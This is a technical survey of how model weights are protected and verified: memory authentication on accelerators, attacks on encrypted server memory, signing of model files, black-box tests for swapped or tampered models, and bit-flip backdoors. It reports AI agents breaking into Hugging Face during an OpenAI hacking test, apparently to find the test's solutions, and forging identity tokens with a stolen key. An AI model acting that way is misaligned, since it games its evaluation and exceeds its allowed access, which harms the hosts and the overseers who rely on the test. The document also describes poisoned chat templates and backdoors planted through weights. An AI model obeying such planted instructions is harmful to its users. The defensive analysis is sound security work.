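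The repair that Xuan and colleagues propose is nearly identical to this formula but adds the physical address, which gives little extra protection if each block's position in the layer already determines where it belongs. They also give Securator's block size as 32 bytes, which is the length of its MACs. Its blocks are 64 bytes long.

The method of XORing MACs is older than any of these accelerators. Bellare, Guérin and Rogaway introduced it in 1995 in *XOR MACs*, which the papers on Securator and SeDA both cite for its security. In the version that uses a random number, the tag for a message with blocks M₁ to M_n is, in simplified form,

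F(r) XOR F(1, M₁) XOR F(2, M₂) XOR … XOR F(n, M_n),

where F is a function that needs the secret key and r is a fresh random number sent along with the tag. The position of each block is part of the construction, and the proof of security depends on it. The re-permutation attack therefore succeeds only against a designer who borrows the method and leaves out the index. It's a useful warning, but nothing in these papers shows a published accelerator that made the mistake.

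The term F(r) prevents an attacker from XORing several observed tags to make a valid tag for a new message. Securator has no such term, but it has less need for one because its totals stay on the chip and its version numbers prevent two different blocks from legitimately having the same labels.

A secret key is also important here. If an attacker could compute the 64-bit tags himself and choose between two versions of a block at somewhat more than 64 positions, he could almost always find a combination with the right total by solving a set of linear equations, which a computer can do almost instantly. Including the position in each tag would not prevent this. An ordinary cryptographic hash of the whole layer doesn't have this weakness.

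### What a moved block decrypts to

The two papers also differ on what happens after a successful attack. The 2025 paper warns that rearranging blocks can prevent correct decryption. In the 2026 paper, Xuan and colleagues write that each tile (their term for a larger group of data the accelerator handles at once) decrypts correctly and that the errors come from the altered order. Both papers give the same encryption formula, which includes the address in the pad, and under that formula the 2025 paper's description is correct.

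If an attacker moves a block from address a to address b, the chip removes the wrong pad and gets

P XOR pad(a) XOR pad(b).

The weight 5 from the earlier example is stored as 11010111. If an attacker moves this byte to an address where the pad is 01101001, the chip decrypts it to 10111110, or −66. A different pad would give a different number, so the result is random noise rather than a genuine weight in the wrong place.

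Replacing weights with noise does more damage than reordering them within a layer. Suppose a layer's 8-bit weights have a root mean square of 25 steps. Replacing a weight with another from the same layer causes an expected squared change of 2 × 25², or 1,250. A random byte has a mean square of about 5,460, so replacing the weight with noise causes an expected squared change of about 6,100, nearly five times as much.

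The difference is extreme with 16-bit floating-point (FP16) weights. Half of all FP16 bit patterns represent infinity, "not a number" or a number with a magnitude of at least 2, while most trained weights are far smaller than 2. One pattern in 32 is infinity or "not a number", and a 64-byte block holds 32 weights, so moving a single block has a 64% chance of putting at least one such value into the network. Exchanging two blocks would probably be enough to ruin the model, so the attacker wouldn't need to find a clever order.

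The 2026 description holds for some systems. Encryption that uses the same key everywhere and ignores the address, such as AES in its simplest mode, decrypts a block correctly wherever it lies. So does encryption whose pad depends only on a counter stored beside the data, because an attacker can move the counter too. In both cases, if an attacker reorders the blocks, the chip computes with genuine weights at the wrong connections.

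A dishonest host could make the accelerator use weights in the wrong order even with address-dependent encryption and perfect MACs, because the host supplies the address of each tile. If it supplies the address of tile 6 when the computation needs tile 2, the chip reads unaltered data from the address where they belong, so the data decrypt and verify correctly. A check of the memory alone would therefore miss the substitution. GuardNN's hash of the instructions and their arguments covers this case, provided that the user knows the correct sequence.

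Pads can also repeat within a block. AES produces only 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads, and Securator has four AES circuits to make them. A cheaper chip might use one pad for all four parts. *SeDA* points out that this would expose the weights, because zero is often the most common value in a network. An attacker who finds the most frequent encrypted value can guess that it stands for zero, work out the pad, and decrypt the rest of the block.

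Xuan and colleagues avoid this with a single AES circuit. They XOR its pad with several round keys, which AES derives from the main key anyway, to get a different pad for each part. This saves hardware, but any two pads in a block then differ by the XOR of two round keys, and that difference is the same in every block. Someone who knew the contents of one block could learn the difference and use it to find out how the parts of every other block differ from each other. The 2025 paper doesn't discuss this. The security analysis in the 2026 paper argues that each pad looks random by itself, but this doesn't establish that several pads look random together.

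### Overlapping tiles and false alarms

A check can also fail by rejecting genuine data. Accelerators often read overlapping tiles, since a filter at the edge of one tile needs some numbers from the next. If the chip XORs the MAC of the overlapping part into the total twice, the two copies cancel and the total no longer matches, even without tampering. A similar problem arises if one layer writes its results in tiles of one shape and the next layer reads them in tiles of another.

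Securator counts only the first read of each tile toward the comparison with the previous layer. Xuan and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when the two layers use tiles of different shapes, so they choose an authenticated block size that fits both. Suppose one layer uses tiles 6 units long, the next uses tiles of 4, and the two overlap by 2. The parts outside the overlap then have lengths 4 and 2. The greatest common divisor of 4, 2 and 2 is 2, so with blocks of length 2, no block crosses a tile edge, and the chip can read and check exactly the blocks it needs.

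The method requires all tile shapes to be known before the model runs, which is not a problem for fixed networks. But tile shapes with a small common divisor could force very small blocks, which would increase the number of MACs to compute.

### What the simulations measured

Neither paper measures how much accuracy a model loses after a re-permutation attack. Xuan and colleagues present the attack as an algorithm and a diagram, in which someone swaps tiles 2 and 6, but they do not run a network on the rearranged data. Their experiments measure the protection's overhead in simulations of 13 networks, from a small digit classifier to a transformer, running on a server chip (Google's first TPU) and a phone chip (Samsung's Exynos 990).

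| Simulated protection | Extra traffic, server | Extra traffic, phone | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-like, 64-byte blocks | 30% | 28.29% | 22.04% | 21.10% |
| MGX-like, 64-byte blocks | 12.51% | 12.63% | 10.93% | 10.95% |
| XOR of MACs per layer | 0.12% | 0.03% | under 1% | almost none |

The middle row is close to the 12.5% expected from an 8-byte MAC per 64 bytes, which suggests that the simulation handles at least this part correctly. The 2026 paper also reports the energy used by memory accesses, which rose by about 30% with SGX-like protection, about 13% with MGX-like protection, and less than 1.6% with layer MACs.

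The comparison somewhat overstates the new design's advantage because it runs *MGX* with 64-byte blocks, although larger blocks are one of *MGX*'s two main ideas. With 512-byte blocks, its simulated slowdown fell to 4.28% on the server chip and 2.90% on the phone chip. The simulations also leave out Securator, the design most similar to the new one. The results therefore show that layer totals add little overhead, as Shrivastava and Sarangi had already found, but not how much the changes by Xuan and colleagues improve on Securator.

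None of the results depends on whether each block's MAC includes the block's position. Leaving the position out saves almost nothing, because the chip already has the address it is reading from and can add those few bytes to the hash input without any memory traffic.

### Verdicts that come after the computation

With a MAC for each block, the chip can reject bad data before using it. A MAC for a whole layer can be checked only after the chip has read the entire layer, and by then it has already computed with most of the weights. *SeDA* also offers a single MAC for all of a model's weights, which needs the least on-chip storage but can be checked only when inference ends.

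For a language model, the delay can be short. A card that reads two terabytes a second can read 14 gigabytes of weights in seven milliseconds. If the system holds back each token until the check succeeds, no wrong output leaves the chip. A system that sends its output immediately, such as a controller that steers a machine, would act on a wrong output before the check finished.

GPUThor took over host computers within the 10 milliseconds between an error and the shutdown, but it did so by corrupting page tables. Altered weights only make a model compute wrong numbers, so a brief delay in detecting them is less dangerous if those numbers aren't used. If the same check also covers program code or memory addresses, a delay is just as dangerous as it was with GPUThor, so designers would do better to verify code and addresses block by block.

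A later check also locates the damage less precisely. A block MAC identifies the damaged 64 or 512 bytes, which the operator could reload, while a model MAC shows only that something among billions of weights is wrong. Securator reboots the system after any failure, so an attacker who can flip one bit an hour could keep such an accelerator out of service for much of the day, as they could with ECC memory.

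### Protection in commercial hardware

Commercial processors offer less than these research designs. The older version of Intel's SGX had the full set of encryption, MACs, version numbers and a hash tree, but Shrivastava and Sarangi report that the overhead of these protections limited the protected memory to between 128 and 256 megabytes. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each is more than 50 times too large to fit. Hua and colleagues cite slowdowns of 5 to 20 times for neural networks run within this limit.

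Intel removed this version from its 11th and 12th generations of processors. The server version can encrypt up to 512 gigabytes, but Shrivastava and Sarangi note that reaching that size meant removing hardware protection for integrity and against replay. They compare it to AMD's SEV, which encrypts the memory of whole virtual machines.

Server SGX uses AES in XTS mode, which needs no counters. It encrypts the data directly in 16-byte blocks and mixes in the address. Flipping one stored bit therefore scrambles the whole block, so an attacker can't make a precise change as in counter mode. But if the weights are 16-bit, a scrambled block becomes eight random weights, any of which may be very large. Moving a block to a different address also scrambles it. An old block restored to its original address still decrypts correctly, because the encryption doesn't include a version number.

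In 2025, researchers attacked encrypted server memory with Battering RAM, a circuit board that costs about 50 dollars and sits between the processor and its DDR4 memory. The board behaves normally while the machine starts up, then silently redirects chosen memory accesses so that the attacker can record encrypted data and replay it. The attack defeated both Intel's server SGX and a recent version of AMD's SEV. The processor would have detected the replayed data if it had checked a version number on every read.

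TEE.fail, published later the same year, attacks DDR5 memory by observing traffic on the memory bus without altering it. On the processors it targets, the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same bits, so an observer can recognise when a value recurs. The researchers used these patterns to recover the keys a machine uses to prove to customers that it is running in protected mode. With a stolen key, an operator could also falsely claim that a customer's model was on a protected GPU.

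Both attacks require someone to open the server and install hardware, and Intel and AMD don't promise to resist attacks of that kind. This is a minor concern for an owner who runs a model on their own guarded machines, but a larger one for the customer of an untrusted cloud company. The cloud operator might install the hardware, and the encryption was supposed to keep that operator out. Replaying old weights would help such an operator mainly after a model update.

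NVIDIA's H100, a confidential-computing GPU, encrypts and authenticates data crossing the bus between the host and the card, so a dishonest host can't read or alter weights in transit. It doesn't encrypt the card's own high-bandwidth memory or compute MACs for it. NVIDIA treats this memory as part of the protected package because the stacked chips sit next to the processor, with no exposed wires or sockets where someone could easily insert a board. Hardware access controls block ordinary reads and writes by the host and other devices, but they don't detect bits that flip inside the memory, so the card relies on ECC for that.

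## Hashes and signatures on model files

Memory MACs can't detect changes made before the weights reached the chip, so the owner also needs to check that the file is the one its publisher released.

### One signature for many files

A large language model usually comes as a folder, with the weights split across several files of a few gigabytes each. The folder also contains an index that lists which file contains which matrix, a configuration file with the number and size of the layers, and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

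Publishers avoid this by signing all the files together. The signing software hashes every file and lists the resulting digests in a file called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry gives a file's path and its digest. The software then signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key.

The user's software checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the digests with those in the manifest. Changing a single weight changes the digest of its file. If an attacker writes the new digest into the manifest, the signature is no longer valid. The attacker can also sign the new manifest with their own key, which the check detects only if the user knows whose key to expect.

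### Why the manifest needs names

Suppose a model stores one matrix per file, and the matrices of layers 7 and 8 have the same shape and number format. An attacker swaps the two files. The table shows only two characters of each digest.

| File | Digest when signed | Digest after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| layer_07 | 7c | 19 |
| layer_08 | 19 | 7c |
| layer_09 | e4 | e4 |

If the publisher had signed only the set of digests {19, 7c, e4}, the check would pass, because swapping the files doesn't change the set. The model would use layer 8's weights in layer 7. A manifest that pairs layer_07 with 7c exposes the swap. This is the re-permutation attack applied to files instead of memory blocks, and it has the same remedy.

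If someone swapped two safetensors files, the loader would often detect it, because each file's header lists the names of its matrices. But some files contain the same names. For example, two adapters (small sets of extra weights that fit a model to one task or customer) normally have identical layouts if they are for the same model. If someone swapped two customers' adapters, each customer would get the other's version without an error message.

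A different weakness of hashing all the files as one long string is that the hash does not fix where one file ends and the next begins. The files "12" and "345" form the same string as "123" and "45", so both pairs have the same hash. Computing a separate digest for each file fixes these boundaries.

The manifest should also list every file in the model's folder. Sigstore's *Releases*, the release notes for the main signing tool, mentions an option to ignore unlisted files, which is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the folder. However, some loaders prefer one weight format when a folder contains two. With the option on, an attacker could add a file in the preferred format and replace the model without changing any signed file.

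### Headers, templates and tokenizers

Swapping the byte positions listed for two matrices in a safetensors header puts each matrix in the other's layer. The header also states the number format, and changing it can reduce a layer's weights to nearly zero without altering any of their bytes. FP16 and BF16 numbers both take up two bytes, so the data still fit if someone relabels FP16 weights as BF16. The FP16 bit pattern for 0.5 stands for 2⁻¹⁵ in BF16, or about 0.00003, and the pattern for 0.05 stands for about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

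A hash of the whole file covers the header too, so even a harmless edit to a description there invalidates the signature. A developer could avoid this by hashing only the numbers, but that would be safe only if the hash also included each matrix's name, shape and number format. Even then, it would miss changes to the rest of the file.

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in the GGUF format, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In two of them, the uploader had placed an 11-megabyte Windows program after the last matrix, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The malicious files also had poisoned chat templates. A chat template is the text that software wraps around each user's message, so whoever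 controls it can add instructions to every conversation. A digest of the weights alone would not detect the added program or the poisoned templates.

The smaller files in the folder matter as much as the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loader to malicious code. An altered tokenizer can do damage without any code. If someone swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no" in it, the model receives "no" when the user types "yes", and the user sees "no" when the model chooses "yes". The effect is the same as swapping the corresponding rows in the model's weight matrices.

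### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its format. A signature file contains the manifest, one signature over it, and optional notes. This file is separate from the model, so signing does not change the model's files. Signing works for any file format and size. The documentation of the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, likewise describes the signed content as a list of file paths, each paired with a digest.

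The publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or a key in a hardware device. Google (2025), which helped develop the tool, recommends Sigstore, an open-source signing system, as the default. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account, so there is no long-lived key to guard. To verify a model, the user enters the account that should have signed it and the company that manages the login (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

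Sigstore also records each signing in a public log from which no one can remove entries. The user's software checks that the signature is in the log. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, publishers should watch the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

A dishonest publisher could sign two versions of a model under the same name and send them to different users, and each version would verify. Both signatures would be in the log, so someone who compared the entries could discover the second version. Google's argument that the system rules out these split-view attacks is therefore too strong when the publisher is dishonest.

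Checking a model takes little time. In an older table from Sigstore, verifying a 14-gigabyte language model took 1.8 seconds and signing it took 2.1 seconds. The delay matters little because the operator only has to check a file once per load.

### Who signs and who checks

OpenSSF calls signing essential because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. In *Signing ML Artifacts*, the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, identifies the points between a model's producer and its consumer where someone should create or verify a signature. A model often changes several times along the way, so a company that fine-tunes or converts it should verify the version it receives and sign the version it passes on.

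HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that two large catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are "actively adopting" it, which could mean anything from a trial to a signature on every model. Google also planned to build signing into the upload process of model repositories. This would probably increase adoption more than any recommendation, since publishers would not have to install anything.

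Users also have to check the signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models on Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run software across groups of machines. The check is automatic, so employees don't have to remember to run a command.

### Sameness is not quality

If an employee alters the weights in the company's storage before they are signed, the signing software hashes the altered files, and every customer who verifies the altered model will find that the signature is valid. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where digital files come from, accordingly says that signatures help against modifications made after signing.

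Records of how a model was built can narrow this gap. On the signing project's discussion page, ralphbean distinguishes the signature from a provenance record, which describes how the model was built, and from a bill of materials, which lists its components and training data. A provenance record could show that the released file doesn't match the output of the training run. It would not help if the publisher had trained a hidden function into the model, as El Feghali and colleagues disclosed doing with their key-locked language models.

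An old release also passes the check. When OpenSSF introduced its format in 2025, it had not yet added the version number, though it planned to, so the user has to know from another source which release to expect.

### Between the check and the use

A check protects the user only if the software then loads the same files it checked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a failure of this kind in Diffusers, a library for running image-generating models. Diffusers made one request to a repository to check for program code the user hadn't approved, then fetched the files with a second request. Someone who could edit the repository had about 0.3 seconds between the two requests to change what the user would receive. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026 by moving the check to the moment the library loads the code.

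That check looked for unapproved code, but a signature check has the same weakness if it verifies one copy of a model and the program later downloads another. The safest order is to download the files, verify the local copy, and load that copy without letting anyone else write to it in between.

Once the weights are in memory, the signature no longer protects them. After an operator verifies a model, a program with enough privileges can overwrite the weights in memory while the files on disk still match the manifest. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore covers stored files but not a model's outputs. The draft, one contributor's proposal rather than a standard, would have the server sign each output together with the model's version. But a server that didn't check its own memory would put a valid signature and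 the correct version on answers from altered weights.

### Harmless changes that break the signature

Digest checks can also raise false alarms. Users typically convert a 16-bit model to 8 or 4 bits, and often to another file format, to run it on a laptop. The conversion changes every weight file's digest, so the publisher's signature no longer applies, even if the model answers almost exactly as before. A function-preserving permutation has the same effect. A hash function gives unrelated digests for similar inputs, so the new digest doesn't show whether someone rounded one weight or replaced the whole model.

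Many people download converted models made by strangers. Whoever converts a model can sign the new files, but users then have to trust that person as well as the original publisher. C2PA suggests that the signed record of an unpacked dataset can list the compressed file it came from as an "ingredient". A similar record for a converted model would identify the original, though it wouldn't prove that the conversion was faithful.

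Someone who has the signed original can test the converted file against it directly. If the conversion software always gives the same result, repeating the conversion should produce a file with the same digest. If the conversion used simple rounding, they can also check each weight, because the stored integer times the step size should be within half a step of the original. With a step size of 0.01, an original weight of 0.0523 has to become 5, so a stored 7 would be an error or a sign of tampering. This test is too strict for conversion methods that adjust the rounding to preserve accuracy.

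### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. The company believes the agents were looking for the test's solutions. According to its later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test.

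An intruder inside Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, might have altered weights that millions of people download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, and that it verified its own software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as clean. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later report, explains that the packages and images matched their expected digests. Neither account describes such a comparison for the model files, so the finding about them is weaker.

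The agents obtained write access to some of the company's source code, although a review found no unauthorised changes there. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading such findings as proof that the intruder could not have changed anything. A log search can miss changes that were never recorded, but a matching digest shows that the file is the same whatever the logs contain.

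Rehashing everything would be a large but feasible job. In the scan that Faisal describes, the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes. At the speed in Sigstore's table, one machine could hash that much in about four days if the storage could supply the data fast enough. Finding reliable digests to compare with would be harder. If an intruder can write to the systems where the site keeps its reference digests, he can change both the file and the digest. A publisher's signature avoids this problem because the private key was never on the site. Users who had recorded a model's digest before July could also have checked the model themselves.

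### Stolen keys and users who never check

A signature is trustworthy only if the signing key is kept under control. noze reports that during the same break-in, the agents obtained a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, which programs present to prove who they are, and used it to make their own cryptographically valid tokens. Someone who stole a publisher's model-signing key could similarly sign an altered model, and no calculation on the files would reveal the forgery.

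Sigstore's certificates are short-lived, so a stolen key soon becomes nearly useless, but a thief with the publisher's login can request a new certificate. The forged signature would appear in the public log, where the publisher could find it. If the publisher checks the log once a day, users could download and successfully verify the altered model for up to a day before the publisher notices.

Many attackers do not need a key. In 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text, into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added a program that steals passwords and other data. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated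 the number. A signature would have protected only users who checked for one from OpenAI. The attackers could have signed their files as Open-OSS, and the check would have succeeded for any user who took the expected name from the repository's page.

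## Testing behaviour, and tampering that passes the tests

Someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't have the files needed to check a signature or the memory access needed to compute a checksum. They can only check the model by sending inputs and comparing its answers with those of the intact model.

Asking the provider for a hash doesn't help if the provider is dishonest. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that such a provider can hash the original model and serve another, perhaps to save money. They cite a compressed VGG-16 that takes up 49 times less storage and loses only 0.33% of its accuracy.

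### How many tests it takes

Suppose tampering changes the model's answer on a share p of all inputs, and a tester sends k inputs chosen independently at random. Each input has a probability of 1 − p of getting the same answer as before, so the chance that at least one reveals the tampering is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If tampering changes half of all answers, ten tests have a 99.9% chance of detecting it. If it changes one answer in 1,000, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of detecting it, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600 tests. A backdoor with a secret trigger can change almost none of the answers in testing, because ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger.

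If k tests find no changed answers, the formula implies that p is probably below 3/k, since a larger share would have produced at least one changed answer 95% of the time. A thousand identical answers therefore suggest that tampering has changed fewer than 0.3% of answers to inputs of the kind tested, but they give no information about other kinds of input.

These figures assume that the tester compares each answer with the intact model's answer to the same input. Measuring accuracy is much less sensitive. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, accuracy on 1,000 new images varies by about 1.4 percentage points from one sample to the next, so a one-point drop could easily be chance. Accuracy also stays the same if 3% of answers go from right to wrong and another 3% go from wrong to right, although 1,000 direct comparisons would almost certainly reveal the difference.

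### Inputs that react to small changes

A tester can detect more tampering by choosing inputs on which even a slight alteration changes the answer. Suppose the last two hidden neurons of a classifier have the values 4 and 3 for some image. The output weights are 0.50 and 0.20 for "cat" and 0.30 and 0.46 for "dog", so the scores are 2.60 for "cat" and 2.58 for "dog". Raising the 0.46 weight to 0.47 lifts the score for "dog" to 2.61, which changes the answer to "dog". The tester would miss the same alteration on an image where one class scored far higher than the other.

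He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, construct such inputs with the help of gradients. They start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels step by step to increase

S = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)²,

where ∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ is the rate at which output yᵢ changes with weight wⱼ. The image has to stay close to the original, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise it as a test. Each one took 3.2 seconds to generate.

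One sensitive image may not be enough to detect tampering, because if a neuron's value is zero for that image, changes to the weights that carry the neuron's output onward don't affect the model's output. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 images for each model and selected a few that together activated as many neurons as possible.

The tests covered four kinds of tampering. Tampering counted as detected when the model's top answer changed on at least one image. The table compares ordinary images with sensitive ones. The values of p follow from the formula and the number of ordinary images needed.

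| Tampering | Ordinary images needed to miss only 1 case in 1,000 | Implied p | Missed with 1 sensitive image | Missed with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 28 | 22% | 5.93% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 125 | 5% | 12.26% | 0.01% |
| Stop signs misread as one chosen sign | 116 | 6% | 2.20% | 0.00% |
| Compressed image classifier | 189 | 4% | 48.93% | 4.72% |

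With eight sensitive images, the test missed the compressed model 0.04% of the time. Another table in the paper gives 18 as the number needed for a miss rate of one in 1,000, which is inconsistent with that result, but both 8 and 18 are far below 189.

The implied values of p also show that this tampering was not very subtle, since the backdoored face recogniser gave a different answer for roughly one ordinary image in five. The later attacks by Bai and colleagues, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%, would be a harder test.

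More detailed answers make detection easier. Testing with one sensitive image missed 5.93% of the backdoor cases when the model returned only its top answer, but none when it returned every class's probability to two decimal places. He and colleagues also simulated an attacker who generated his own sensitive images and retrained the altered model to answer them correctly. The retraining made the tampering easier to detect because it moved the model even further from the original. With one test image, the miss rate for the first stop-sign attack fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

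The method generates images using only the last layer's weights, because every attack known at the time changed that layer. Galil and colleagues have since ruined networks by flipping sign bits in early layers. Changing an early layer would probably still alter the network's answer for an image whose top classes are nearly tied, but the experiments didn't test this.

He and colleagues guarantee that the test never raises a false alarm, because the same network always gives the same output for the same image. Language models served over the internet don't always give the same output for the same input, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

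### Which model is behind the interface?

Companies sell access to language models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. Researchers have developed tests to check whether a company's API serves the model the company advertises. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier audit found that a third of the Llama services it tested deviated from the reference weights.

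The obvious test is to run the same model locally and compare the answers. Most services choose each token with some randomness, but some let the customer switch it off so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The answers from the API services never exactly matched those from their local copies.

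Rounding differences between GPUs or software can change a model's answer even if its weights are unchanged. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. If each token had a 1% chance of differing, a 200-token answer would match in full only about 13% of the time.

Once honest answers sometimes differ, a single mismatch proves nothing, and the tester has to look for an unusual number of them. Suppose a share f of answers differs without any tampering. In k tests, the number of mismatches varies by about √(kf) through chance, while tampering adds about kp. For the extra mismatches to exceed twice the chance variation, k has to be at least

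4f/p².

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.05, the tester needs 200,000 tests and must also know f very precisely. Without noise, 3,000 tests would give a 95% chance of detection.

A statistical test can allow for randomness by comparing many answers. Cai and colleagues examined a test that counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If the API serves the reference model, an answer from the API and an answer from the reference model should agree as often as two answers from the same source. Suppose that pairs from the API agree in 12 positions on average, pairs from the reference model also agree in 12, and mixed pairs agree in only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the tester repeatedly splits all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the statistic.

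Cai and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time and used it on models whose weights they had quantized to 8 bits. For a smaller model, the test detected fewer than 20% of the substitutions, and usually only about 5%, which is no better than chance. It worked better on larger models, but detection fell to about 5% again when the simulated provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantized version.

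Other tests did no better at detecting quantized models. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish an original model's answers from those of its quantized version, using 10,000 examples of each. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Benchmark scores were also unreliable for detecting quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, and a version with 8-bit floating-point weights scored 77.84%. On a set of difficult science questions, the quantized version scored higher, 33.21% against 29.55%. Quantization slightly changes most of a model's weights, so behaviour can stay almost the same even when billions of weights change.

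Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens, contain more information than the output text. Cai and colleagues call them the strongest software evidence, but the values differed between GPU types and versions of the same software. In March 2025, some large providers returned no log probabilities.

Two other methods try to get more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each API answer's score with the scores of answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, the API's answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, a model gives some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are varies by model, so the pattern of one-token answers can identify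 it. This is useful for telling models apart, but it would reveal a few altered weights only if they changed how often the model gives each number.

A dishonest provider can also send prompts that look like tests, such as public exam questions or odd-looking prompts, to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Someone who has only flipped bits in memory can't redirect requests, so this matters more for substitution than for Rowhammer.

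Cai and colleagues regard protected hardware as the most robust solution, because the chip can attest which weights it loaded. On an H100 that served 64 requests at once, protected mode reduced output by less than 3%. But the customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, and bits can still flip in the card's memory after the weights are loaded.

### Tampering designed to pass

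Quantization preserves a model's behaviour because its designers want a model that is cheaper to run and works as well as the original. An attacker can also try to preserve behaviour on ordinary inputs while changing the answers that matter to him.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes the Targeted Bit Trojan, a backdoor that an attacker installs by flipping bits in a running model. The attacker triggers it by adding a patch to an image, and all the changed weights are in the last layer. The table gives results for this attack and the two by Bai and colleagues on 8-bit versions of ResNet-18. The flip counts for the two attacks by Bai and colleagues are averages.

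| Attack | Images | Size of the change | Accuracy without the trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | CIFAR-10 | 84 bits in 24 weights | 91.9% → 82.28% | 91.93% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | CIFAR-10 | 413 bits in 97 weights | 91.9% → 89.09% | 93.23% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ImageNet | 150 weights | 69.14% afterwards | 99.98% |
| Bai and colleagues, one chosen image | ImageNet | 7.4 bits | down 0.09% | 100% |
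| Bai and colleagues, trigger | ImageNet | 3.4 bits | down 0.05% | 95.63% |

The Targeted Bit Trojan's best-known result, a backdoor made by flipping 84 of 88 million bits, is the easiest to detect. Accuracy fell by almost ten points, so the model's answers changed on at least 9.6% of ordinary images (p ≥ 0.096). Comparing its answers with the original model's on 50 such images would reveal the change more than 99% of the time. Flipping more bits made the backdoor harder to notice. On ImageNet, the altered network's accuracy was close to the 69.5% that the same researchers reported elsewhere for an intact 8-bit ResNet-18.

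Accuracy without the trigger also depended on which of the ten classes the attacker targeted. With about 150 altered weights on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 80.89% to 91.68%. Moving the patch to another corner of the image sometimes helped. On photographs of house numbers, the accuracy of a different network, VGG-16, fell from 99.56% to 73.87%, and the trigger worked only 73.81% of the time.

The attacks by Bai and colleagues are much harder to find. A fall of 0.05% means that p is at least 0.0005, so 1,000 direct comparisons might have only a 39% chance of revealing the change. Measuring accuracy on 1,000 new images would be useless. The tampering is easier to detect in real memory, because hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't choose, as the *ROBBIN* experiments found.

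These attacks change answers to particular images or to images with a trigger. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2023) describes an attack that weakens the network more generally, by lowering its resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause a wrong answer. After the attack, accuracy on ordinary inputs falls only slightly, but adversarial examples work far more often.

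A simple classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it answers "yes" when x₁ + 0 × x₂ is positive, and in ordinary use x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ is 0. Changing each input by 0.1 can't change any answer. If an attacker raises the second weight from 0 to 20, the ordinary answers stay the same, but changing x₂ by 0.1 now moves the sum by 2, enough to reverse any answer. The attacker could get the same effect by raising the weights of 1,000 unused inputs from 0 to 0.02 each.

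Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nearly perfect attacks exist that alter only a few weights, as do others that alter each weight only slightly. They also report that attacks significantly reduce the resistance of commonly used networks to adversarial examples, including networks trained to withstand them. No number of ordinary tests would find the change in the simple classifier, because p is exactly zero. A tester would have to measure resistance to adversarial examples as well as accuracy.

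### False answers from a language model

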